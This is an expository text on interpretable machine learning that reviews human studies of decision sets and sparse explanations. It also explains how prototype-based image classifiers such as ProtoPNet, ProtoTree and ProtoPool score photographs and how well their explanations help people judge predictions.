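Models other than weighted sums can be complex in ways that the number of features doesn't measure. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. They wanted to find out which kinds of complexity make these lists hard to use, so that designers would know what to penalise in training. For instance, an extra rule might matter less than an extra condition inside a rule.

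The rules described the needs of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. The aliens wanted meals in one story and needed medicines in the other. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiments, gives an example of a rule. An alien who is calm, or who is nodding while the weather is sunny, should get either spices or a combination of vegetables and grains. A small dictionary on the screen listed the foods in each category.

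Participants did three tasks with each list. In simulation, they worked out what the system would recommend for a given alien. In verification, they checked whether a suggested meal or medicine agreed with the rules. The counterfactual task asked whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien were different. The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5), the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5) and the number of times the relevant facts appeared in the list (2 to 5). They estimated how much time each addition cost the people who answered correctly:

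| Addition to the decision set | Extra seconds, recipe story | Extra seconds, clinical story |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.9 (not significant) |

Going from two lines to ten added roughly nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about twenty-four. The effect of concepts was statistically significant in both stories, but the effect of length was significant in only one after correction for the large number of tests. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of decision sets have worked to reduce the overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition. These results suggest that designers should worry more about length and how they introduce new concepts.

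A new concept here was a combination of conditions that recurred in the list. Some lists defined a name for the combination and then used that name, while others wrote the combination out each time. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when it was written out, although the researchers had expected names to help. With names, participants may have lost time looking up the definition on one line and applying it on another.

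The concepts were invented for the experiment, and each name appeared only twice after its definition, so participants had little chance to learn it. The result therefore does not refute the idea that a familiar combination counts as a single chunk. Lage and colleagues cite Schmid and co-workers (2016), who found that recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes speed people up. But Lage and colleagues' result does suggest that when a model computes its own features, a short list of them can be slow to use if the reader has to work out what each one stands for.

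None of the additions had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer over the harder lists and got the same number right. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, six more visible weights doubled the error. The form of the model may explain the difference. In a decision set, a reader can skim past the lines that do not apply, and an extra line adds about a second. In a weighted sum, every feature contributes to every prediction, so a person who skips one gets the wrong total. If this explanation is right, limiting the number of features should matter more for weighted sums than for rules, although no experiment described here compares the two directly.

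Participants also rated how hard each list was to use, and their ratings mostly followed their response times. Questionnaires might therefore be an easy substitute for timing, although Lage and colleagues note that people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they may dislike whatever slows them down.

More than half of the 900 recruits failed the practice questions, and the analysis covers the 367 people who remained, so the results describe people who are already comfortable with logical rules. The ranking of the three kinds of complexity was the same for meals and for medicines, which Lage and colleagues take as a sign that general design principles exist. But the two stories used the same logical structures with different words, so they show only that the apparent seriousness of a decision does not change the ranking. The ranking may not hold for photographs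 or heart recordings, where the features are hard to name.

Some evidence suggests that no single measure of simplicity suits every data set, even within one kind of data. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage, Ross and colleagues used people's performance with candidate models to guide the choice between them, instead of fixing a measure in advance. The measure that people's results supported tended to differ between data sets.

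### A short explanation suits some questions and not others

The task matters as well. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) compared explanations that each gave a weight to every feature of an imaginary alien, such as its pulse rate or how much it glowed. Each explanation was either as faithful as possible, sparse (with many weights set to zero), robust (the same for similar aliens), or both sparse and robust. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, studied ten examples with the correct answers and then answered thirty questions.

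In one task, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. Faithful explanations were clearly best. The doctor's rule often depended on the trait only slightly, and a sparse explanation drops small weights first. One participant noticed that the explanation gave the trait a weight of zero even in training examples where the doctor had used it, and was unsure whether to rely on the explanation.

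In another task, participants judged whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall if one measurement changed. The score followed a steady trend with small ups and downs. A faithful explanation described the slope at one point, which could run against the trend, while a robust explanation described the trend itself. Across all participants, robust explanations were significantly better than sparse ones, but not than any other kind. Some people given robust explanations did well by ignoring them. They noticed that the explanation never changed and worked out the pattern from the examples.

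In the last task, simulation, participants predicted whether the rule would class an alien as healthy. This requires computing a weighted sum, which takes less work with a sparse explanation. The researchers first ran the study with small decision trees in place of people. Trees given the full sum did equally well with faithful and sparse explanations. Trees given only the two largest terms, to imitate a person with little time, did best with sparse explanations. The researchers then gave the task to real people, with and without a countdown on the screen.

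The participants' results only partly supported this. With the countdown, no kind of explanation was significantly better than another across all participants. Nofshin and colleagues report that sparse explanations beat faithful ones, but this seems to come from a separate analysis of the better-scoring half of each group. The study had 156 participants, typically ten per group, so each half was about five people. It is reasonable to hypothesize that sparsity helps under time pressure, but the evidence is weak. The evidence for the finding about forbidden traits is much stronger, since that finding held across all participants.

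Nofshin and colleagues suggest that time pressure may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether short explanations help simulation. This could apply to the apartment experiments, where participants had no time limit but were paid a flat fee, which gave them a reason to hurry. Time pressure would not explain why the benefit there was so much larger when the weights were visible.

### Why larger models sometimes seem easier to understand

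Some studies have found that larger models or fuller explanations are sometimes more interpretable, contrary to the case for sparsity. Lage and colleagues cite work by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), Elomaa, and Kulesza and co-workers (2013) with such findings. They consider it unclear whether the conflict comes from differences in models, tasks, fields or definitions of interpretability.

Kulesza and colleagues varied how sound and how complete a recommender system's explanations were. Less sound explanations were partly untrue about the system, and less complete ones left things out. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' summary, completeness mattered more than soundness for giving people an accurate picture of how the system worked, but people lost trust when soundness fell too low.

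The conflict may come from the difference between a sparse model and a short explanation of a dense one. The two-feature apartment formula was short but complete, while a short explanation of the recommendation system left out part of what the system did.

The studies also measured different outcomes. A short calculation makes it easier to work out one prediction, while extra detail may help people form a general picture of a system or judge whether it seems reasonable. A reader may distrust a medical model with three features because it leaves out something every doctor would check. A longer model that includes it can seem more sensible but be harder to calculate. This is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but none of these studies tested it.

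Lage and colleagues describe a study of clinical decision support in which Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) found that very detailed explanations raised trust but also led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but lowered trust. In the apartment experiments, seeing just two weights was enough to make people accept a bad price. The amount of detail may therefore matter less than whether the explanation gives people a reason to stop examining the case themselves.

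## How can a neural network decide by comparing an input with past cases?

Case-based reasoning is older than deep learning. In its simplest form, a program stores past problems with their answers, retrieves the one most similar to a new problem and reuses its answer. The nearest-neighbour method classifies this way. To label a handwritten digit, it finds the most similar digits in the training data and chooses the most common label among them. Those digits also serve as the explanation.

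Measuring similarity is the hard part of comparing an input with past cases. A handwritten 3 shifted by two pixels looks like the same digit to a person, but many of its dark pixels no longer overlap with those of the original. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, note that nearest-neighbour methods tend to perform poorly on raw pixels and on hand-designed features. They measured distance in a network's latent space instead, because training can arrange that space so that images of the same digit lie close together.

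Their prototype network has an encoder that compresses the 784 pixels of a digit into a vector of 40 numbers. The network also stores 15 prototypes, vectors of the same length, and calculates the squared distance from the encoded image to each one (the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' corresponding numbers). A final layer computes a score for each digit as a weighted sum of the 15 distances. If there were one prototype per digit, and each digit's score were minus the distance to its prototype, the network would choose the digit with the nearest prototype. In practice, training also adjusts the weights, so each score can depend on all 15 distances.

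People can't interpret a vector of 40 numbers, so the network has a decoder that turns each prototype into a picture. The loss penalises wrong answers and poor reconstructions, and it also contains two terms for interpretability. One pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training image, so that the decoder is likely to produce a realistic digit. The other pulls every encoded training image towards at least one prototype, so that the prototypes represent the whole data set.

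This design works less well for photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images. Whole-image prototypes are also too coarse to distinguish two sparrows that differ mainly in the head. Chen and colleagues therefore designed ProtoPNet, a part-prototype network that compares parts of images and needs no decoder.

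### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. Its first layers, which come from an ordinary image network, turn a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each of these 49 patch vectors describes one region of the photograph and contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Each species has its own ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

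For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance to all 49 patch vectors, converts the distances into similarities and keeps the largest one:

$$g_j(\mathbf{x}) = \max_{\mathbf{z}} \; \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right), \qquad d^2 = \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert^2$$

Here **p**ⱼ is the prototype, **z** runs over the patch vectors of photograph **x**, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each species' score is a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities, and the softmax function turns the 200 scores into probabilities.

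Suppose there are only two species with two prototypes each, ε is 0.0001, and each species gives a weight of 1 to its own prototypes and 0 to the other's. The distances in this table belong to the closest patch for each prototype:

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Species score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, head | 0.1 | 2.40 | |
| Species A, wing | 0.5 | 1.10 | 3.50 |
| Species B, head | 4 | 0.22 | |
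| Species B, wing | 4 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Softmax gives species A a probability of about 95 per cent. A perfect match would have a similarity of 9.21. The similarity falls towards zero as the distance from the prototype grows, with the steepest fall at short distances. Raising the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the similarity by 1.30, while raising it from 4 to 4.4 lowers it by only 0.02. Most of a species' score therefore comes from close matches.

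Because the network takes the maximum similarity, a wing pattern counts equally wherever it appears in the picture. Enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of similarities into a heat map over the photograph can also show where the match is. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored woodpecker head, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing. A user can read the prediction as a scoring sheet with a pair of pictures, a similarity and a weight on each line.

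### How training places the prototypes

Training requires only a species label for each photograph, so nobody has to mark heads and wings. It has three stages, which can repeat. In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the image layers and the prototypes while the final weights stay fixed. These weights are 1 between a species and its own prototypes, and −0.5 between a species and all other prototypes. In the example above, the negative weights would reduce species A's score to 3.27 and species B's to −1.30.

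The objective in this stage is the usual classification loss plus λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep, where the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of two further terms:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{j:\, \mathbf{p}_j \in P_{y_i}} \; \min_{\mathbf{z}} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert^2$$

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{j:\, \mathbf{p}_j \notin P_{y_i}} \; \min_{\mathbf{z}} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert^2$$

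There are *n* training photographs, *y*ᵢ is the species in photograph *i*, and *P* with subscript *y*ᵢ is that species' set of prototypes. The cluster term, Clst, penalises the smallest distance between any patch in a photograph and any prototype of the right species. The separation term, Sep, uses the smallest distance to a prototype of a wrong species and has a minus sign, so it rewards distance. If the smallest squared distance from a patch in a sparrow photograph is 0.2 to a sparrow prototype and 1.5 to another species' prototype, the photograph contributes 0.2 to the average in Clst and −1.5 to the average in Sep.

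The separation term and the negative weights discourage prototypes that would match many species. A prototype of blue sky, for example, would lie close to patches in photographs of many kinds of bird. Some background prototypes remain, but Chen and colleagues found that they can usually recognise these automatically and then remove them. The training patches nearest to a background prototype usually come from several species, which gives it away.

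The second stage is projection. The algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of the same species:

$$\mathbf{p}_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{\mathbf{z} \in Z_j} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert$$

where *Z*ⱼ contains all the patch vectors from photographs of that species.

In the third stage, the image layers and prototypes stay fixed while training adjusts the final weights. An L1 penalty applies only to the weights between a species and the prototypes of other species, and pushes them from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues use it to avoid arguments such as "this is a woodpecker because it does not look like a sparrow". As with the lasso, this optimisation problem is convex. ProtoPNet therefore combines case-based reasoning with sparse weights.

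### What projection guarantees

Before projection, a prototype is a point in latent space that may not correspond to any real image. Projection replaces it with the exact vector that the network computes for a patch of a training photograph, so the patch shown to the user is the one whose vector the network uses. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with models whose prototypes are averages of many examples. Such averages can organise the latent space and produce good predictions, but there is no image of them to show the user.

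Moving the prototypes can change predictions, and Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. If the prototypes move only a little compared with their distances from the photograph's patches, the correct species' score can fall by at most

$$\Delta = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and no other score can rise by more than Δ. Here *m*′ is the number of prototypes per species, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how far the prototypes may move. The prediction stays the same if the correct species leads by at least 2Δ. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. With ten prototypes per species, Δ is at least 6.9 for every permitted δ, so the leading species must be about 14 points ahead, which is more than one perfect match can contribute. In practice, designers rely on repeating the stages. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) reports that projection may reduce accuracy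 early in training but that the effect settles down later.

Projection does not explain why two patches are similar. The similarity of 6.499 between the woodpecker's head and the stored head could come from the red crown, the shape of the bill or the lighting, and the score does not show which. The reason lies in the image layers, which are as hard to follow as those of any other network. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain ProtoPNet's learned prototypes. Similarity in latent space need not even correspond to anything a person can see, and *PIP Net* (2023) warns that a single prototype could represent both a sun and a dog if both are evidence for the same class.

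The displayed rectangle is also an approximation. ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the training photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of values. A patch vector can depend on pixels outside that rectangle because each successive layer combines information from a wider area.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype networks, gives three reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable by design. The final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two, but the third depends on how training turns out, so people have to check it by looking at the prototypes.

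### Measuring similarity by angle

The squared distance in ProtoPNet depends on the direction and length of the vectors. Two patches with feature values (1, 2) and (3, 6) have the same features in the same proportions, but the squared distance between them is 20. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, depends only on direction, so its value for these patches is 1, the highest possible.

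Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, found that this substitution improved the accuracy of five part-prototype designs. It also made the original ProtoPNet less sensitive to the settings used in training. The *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) gives these results for ProtoPNet on the bird photographs, with three different image networks supplying the patch vectors:

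| Image network | Accuracy, squared distance | Accuracy, cosine | Distinct prototypes, squared distance | Distinct prototypes, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 69.2% | 78.6% | 1,983 | 1,062 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 86.5% | 1,682 | 829 |
| VGG-19 | 69.2% | 73.4% | 2,134 | 809 |

Several prototypes may project onto the same patch, so a model can end up with fewer distinct prototypes than it started with. This happened more often with cosine similarity, leaving users with fewer pictures to inspect. Earlier papers usually reported the starting number, so they may have overstated how many distinct prototypes their models contained.

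Most of the gain seems to come from ignoring vector length. When Moffett and colleagues kept the squared distance but first rescaled every vector to length 1, accuracy rose to 77.8 per cent with DenseNet-161 and 85.8 per cent with ResNet-50, but fell to 67.3 per cent with VGG-19. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank the patches in the same order. The remaining difference is the logarithm that ProtoPNet applies to the distance, which affects how strongly each match counts and how training proceeds.

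In a user study by Moffett and colleagues, participants judging resemblance preferred the cosine model's matches by three to two, so the more accurate measure may also be the more understandable one in this case. Designers can also let a small network learn the comparison function. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, notes that the resulting score is generally less transparent than a fixed distance. A user who sees two pictures and a learned score can't follow how the network described the pictures or how it compared the descriptions.

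*This Looks Like Those* (2023) instead changes the prototype from a point to a ball in latent space. Every patch inside the ball has the same similarity to the prototype, so the model can show several training patches as equally good examples of it. If these patches show woodpecker heads at different angles and in different light, all with a red crown, the user has a better clue to what the match depends on. The drawback is that the prototype no longer corresponds to a single training patch, as it does after projection.

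### Trees, shared prototypes and movable parts

ProtoPNet compares every photograph with up to 2,000 prototypes, far more than anyone would check. ProtoTree, by Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree that has one prototype at each branching point. The network finds the patch closest to that prototype and sends the photograph to the right with probability

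$$P(\text{right}) = e^{-d}$$

where *d* is the ordinary distance, not the squared one. A distance of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.90, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. A leaf reached by going right at the first of these prototypes and left at the second therefore receives 0.90 × 0.86, or about 78 per cent of the photograph's weight. Every leaf holds a probability for each species, and the prediction is the average over all leaves according to these weights.

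This soft routing makes gradient descent possible. Nauta and colleagues found that switching to yes-or-no branching after training did not reduce accuracy. They also prune leaves that give nearly equal probabilities to all species. On the bird photographs, about 200 prototypes remained, and a typical photograph's path included only eight of them. A user can follow a path such as "red chest, black wing, no black stripe near the eye, so a scarlet tanager". The prototypes are projected only once, after training, because the routing already draws them towards real patches.

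In the tree, the absence of a part counts as evidence, which Nauta and colleagues regard as closer to human reasoning. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* that a tree might call a bird a sparrow only because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, though many other species lack them too. Only one leaf in a binary tree depends on absences alone, so this extreme case is rare. But many paths may contain seven absences and one match, and those eight steps can be less convincing than two good matches in ProtoPNet.

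Another way to reduce the number of prototypes is to let species share them, as Rymarczyk and colleagues do in ProtoPool. The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler are both mainly yellow, but ProtoPNet has to store yellow feathers separately for each. Its separation term also penalises either prototype for matching the other species. ProtoPool keeps one pool of 202 prototypes for all 200 bird species. Each species has up to ten slots, and each slot starts with a nearly equal probability of holding any prototype in the pool. Training gradually concentrates the probability on one prototype, and a penalty prevents a species from filling two slots with the same one. At projection, a prototype's nearest patch may come from any species that uses it.

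ProtoPool also combines the patch similarities differently. ProtoPNet scores a prototype by its maximum similarity over all patches, so a prototype of plain sky would score highly on any photograph containing some sky. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity from the maximum. In one example from the paper, a striped wing has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so it scores 5.58. A prototype that resembles almost every patch has a maximum close to its average, so its score is close to zero.

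Sharing prototypes between species reduces the total number in the model, but the explanation of a single prediction still involves up to ten prototypes for each species. A shared prototype is also less specific, and the user may be shown a patch from one species as evidence for another. Song and colleagues cite a user study in which people found ProtoPool significantly harder to interpret than ProtoPNet.

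*Deformable ProtoPNet* (2022) lets the parts of a prototype move relative to one another. A rigid prototype that covers several neighbouring patches, such as a head with its bill, needs them in the same arrangement in the new photograph, so the match breaks if the bird turns its head. In a deformable prototype, an extra layer predicts how far to shift each part. The network estimates the vector at each new position from the surrounding patches, then adds up the parts' similarities to get the prototype's similarity.

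Movable parts make the explanation longer. Moffett and colleagues, who did not fully tune every model, found that the deformable design with ResNet-50 and cosine similarity reached 86.1 per cent accuracy with 7,904 distinct parts, while ProtoPNet reached 86.5 per cent with 829. *This Looks Better than That* also found little difference in accuracy between rigid and movable prototypes when both used cosine similarity. The predicted shifts add a step that users can see but not explain. Movable parts may be worth these drawbacks for objects that bend or turn a lot, but the results on birds do not give a strong reason to prefer them.

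### When are the cases shown the reason for the decision?

A case-based explanation is faithful when the model computes its prediction from the comparisons, similarities and weights shown. ProtoPNet's complete scoring sheet meets this condition, but a display of only the best matches may not. Suppose species A has one prototype with a similarity of 3.0 and nine with 0.2, while all ten of species B's prototypes have 0.6. With weights of 1, A scores 4.8 and B scores 6.0, so the network predicts B even though the best single match belongs to A. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives a penguin example in which the most similar prototype cannot justify the decision without the less similar ones.

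Post-hoc nearest-neighbour explanations of an ordinary network do not meet this condition. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) surveys such pairings of a network with a separate case-based explainer and calls them twins. The explanation correctly shows which examples are close in latent space, but the network's final layer does not compute those distances and may weigh the features quite differently.

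A network with two learned features might diagnose a disease whenever the first feature exceeds 0.5. It would then diagnose the disease in a new patient with the values (0.6, 5.0), even though the nearest training patients, at (0.4, 5.0) and (0.3, 5.1), are both healthy and a patient with the disease is much farther away, at (0.9, 9.0).

One remedy is to compute the prediction from the same neighbours that are shown on the screen. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) first arranges the latent space by training a version of ProtoPNet on recordings of brain activity. It then replaces the prototypes with all the training recordings and the final layer with a nearest-neighbour calculation.

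Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, try to recover the role of past cases from an ordinary network without changing it. Their networks choose between actions, such as a low, medium or high bid in an electricity market, and each training case records what every action would have earned. The method freezes the trained network and takes the values of its last hidden layer, φ(*x*), as features. It then fits a linear model of the earnings *r*ᵢ(*a*) of each action *a* by least squares. The score of such a model is always a weighted sum over the training cases:

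$$\hat{Q}(x,a) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, r_i(a), \qquad \alpha_i(x) = \phi(x_i)^\top G^{-1} \phi(x), \qquad G = \sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$$

To explain why action *a* beats action *b*, the method multiplies each case's coefficient α by the difference between what the two actions earned in that case. Positive products support *a* and negative ones support *b*. The sum is exact for the fitted model, so the explanation is faithful to that model. How faithful it is to the network depends on how closely the model and the network agree.

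Yan and colleagues prove that the fitted model and the network must choose the same action if the model's best action outscores the next best by more than twice the largest difference between the model's scores and the network's. On the electricity task, 95.5 per cent of test inputs met this condition, compared with 91.9 per cent on a task using census records and 79.9 per cent on one using credit card records. Actual agreement was higher, between 95.3 and 99.2 per cent. The networks were small and used tabular data, and the researchers constructed the earnings themselves, so these figures may not carry over to large image networks.

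Choosing the same action does not imply reasoning from similar cases. For example, if three training cases have values of 1, 2 and 3 on a single feature and a new input has the value 2, the formula gives the cases coefficients of 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7. The case with the value 3 counts for more than the one identical to the input in latent space, because the coefficients come from fitting a line and do not measure similarity.

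The coefficients can also be negative. In case-based decision theory, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1995, a decision-maker judges an action by its results in past cases, weighted by how relevant each case is. Because relevance can't be negative, Yan and colleagues accept a case-based interpretation only when no coefficient is negative. None of the 250 electricity inputs they examined passed this test, and on average 44 per cent of the coefficients were negative. The decomposition is still mathematically valid, but a user should not read the coefficients as relevance.

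Short lists of cases are especially misleading here. In one electricity decision, the fitted model scored the low bid 7.99 above the medium bid. The three supporting and three opposing cases that Yan and colleagues display add up to −0.70, which favours the medium bid, while the thousands of other cases contribute +8.70. A prototype network avoids part of this problem by deciding from a limited number of stored examples, whereas an ordinary network's decision can depend slightly on every case in its training set.

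The ranking of cases is also less stable than the decisions. In an artificial task with known answers, the fitted model agreed with the network on 98.5 per cent of choices halfway through training. But the overlap between the thirty cases with the largest coefficients at that point and the final thirty was only 0.71, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Yan and colleagues also removed the ten cases that most supported a decision and refitted the linear model. The chosen action's lead hardly changed, and the effect was indistinguishable from that of removing ten cases at random. Someone who wants to know whether a decision depends on a few doubtful records would need to remove them and retrain the network.

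## Do comparisons with past cases help people judge a prediction?

Comparisons with past cases help people judge predictions in some experiments and mislead them in others. Similar-looking examples tend to make people accept a prediction, whether or not it is right. People catch more mistakes when the display also marks which parts the network matched, or when it includes examples from competing classes.

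### Bird photographs without names

Designers of prototype networks had mostly argued for them with a few sample explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested two of these networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on people. They ran 19 studies on Mechanical Turk, each with 50 participants, and compared the networks with two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the regions of a photograph that contributed to an ordinary network's prediction. BagNet is interpretable by design. It adds up the evidence for each class from small regions of the photograph and predicts the class with the highest total.

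All four methods classified bird photographs, and the heatmap methods also classified photographs of everyday objects from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In all but two of the studies, Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations instead of what they already knew.

In the agreement task, participants saw ten photographs, one at a time, each with the explanation for one prediction. Five of the predictions were right and five were wrong. For ProtoPNet, the explanation showed the prototypes of the predicted species beside the regions that the network had matched with them. Participants then rated how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. These are the results for birds:

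| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 5.2 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 3.2 |

The difference between the two rates shows how well people distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones. It was largest for ProtoPNet, so its comparisons gave people a little information. The ProtoPNet model in the study classified 79.9 per cent of test photographs correctly. If people accepted its predictions at the rates in the table, about 84 per cent of the predictions they accepted would be correct, only slightly more than if they accepted everything. About 70 per cent of those they rejected would also be correct.

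Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting a claim you have been given. This is plausible, but some participants may simply say yes to most things. The studies had no comparison group without explanations, because people who saw neither names nor explanations would have had nothing to judge.

In a variation that tested the effect of examples more directly, Kim and colleagues added three photographs of the predicted class to the heatmaps. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, people's acceptance of correct predictions rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on the method and the kind of photograph. Their acceptance of wrong predictions changed less, ranging from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 1. The examples therefore helped people confirm correct predictions more than detect wrong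 ones.

In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The results for birds were:

| Correct class chosen when | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

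For the two prototype networks, this task included only photographs that the model had classified correctly. ProtoPNet's 54.5 per cent therefore shows that people could often find the class with the most convincing comparisons, but not that they could detect a mistake. According to the supplementary material, ProtoPNet's explanations were so complex that the researchers cut the task from ten photographs to four, and the study still took twice as long as the heatmap studies.

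GradCAM's lead may come partly from how the researchers prepared the displays. They kept the differences in strength between the four heatmaps, so the brightest one could reveal which class the model had predicted. They removed the similarity scores, weights and totals from ProtoPNet's display and shuffled the prototypes. GradCAM's heatmaps helped people identify the model's answer but not recognise when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, people shown GradCAM picked out its answer 53.6 per cent of the time and the correct answer only 26.4 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

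For everyday objects, people chose correctly 51.2 per cent of the time with GradCAM and 38.4 per cent with BagNet when the model was right. These figures fell to 30.0 and 26.0 per cent when it was wrong. Telling them the object's true class did not improve the results.

ProtoTree needed even more simplification because its tree, with 511 branching points and up to ten steps per photograph, overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Kim and colleagues therefore showed the model's path up to the last two steps and asked participants to judge whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present. The two judgements led to one of four species. Participants chose the correct species 33.8 per cent of the time, which corresponds to about 58 per cent accuracy on each judgement if the two are independent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They scored 86.5 per cent on practice questions with a small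 tree for classifying fruit, so they understood decision trees but had difficulty deciding whether a bird had the part shown.

### Whether people and networks see the same resemblance

Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matched region. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found no significant relation in either task (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12). These p-values and the reported correlations are consistent with a calculation on about ten data points, which is too few to rule out a moderate relation. The evidence of a mismatch is stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

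People used the comparisons as the designers intended. In the agreement task with ProtoPNet, they rated the prototypes' similarity 2.9 out of 4 on average when they accepted the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. But a convincing match did not reliably mean that the prediction was correct, and Hoffmann and co-workers had already shown that someone could exploit the gap between the similarity a network computes and the similarity a person perceives.

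Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, people wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses such as a grocery checkout, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as driving. For ProtoPNet, the high-risk figure was about 9.5 points. An improvement of that size would nearly halve the model's errors, a far bigger benefit than people got from its explanations in the agreement task.

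They may have answered this way because they wanted to be able to question a model, a reason some of them gave. Overconfidence may also have influenced their answers. Participants rated their understanding between fair and good, and the average fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several had expected to do better, and none had expected to do worse.

### Testing prototypes, matches and decisions separately

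Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE on several grounds. It covers only two part-prototype networks and tests them on one data set. Participants rated vague qualities on a four-point scale that different people may interpret differently. They were not shown the similarity scores that the model uses. The rectangles around prototypes often include areas that the network did not respond to, so a prototype that covers background can appear to show part of the bird.

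Davoodi and colleagues replaced the rectangles with outlines around the strongest part of the heat map, and the ratings with choices between two options. They tested six part-prototype networks on photographs of birds, cars, and wild and domestic cats and dogs. One, TesNet, forces the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular in latent space so that each captures something different. Another, SPARROW, adds penalties intended to make prototypes distinct and narrow in scope. For comparison, they included ACE, which groups similar pieces of images into concepts but is not a classifier.

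The tests had three parts. In the first, participants saw two prototypes from different methods and selected one, both or neither as marking a relevant, identifying part of the subject. In the second, they judged in the same way whether a prototype and the region it matched showed the same thing. In the third, they saw a photograph with its ten best-matching prototypes and guessed which class the model had chosen.

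| Method | Prototypes judged interpretable | Matches judged similar | Model's class guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |
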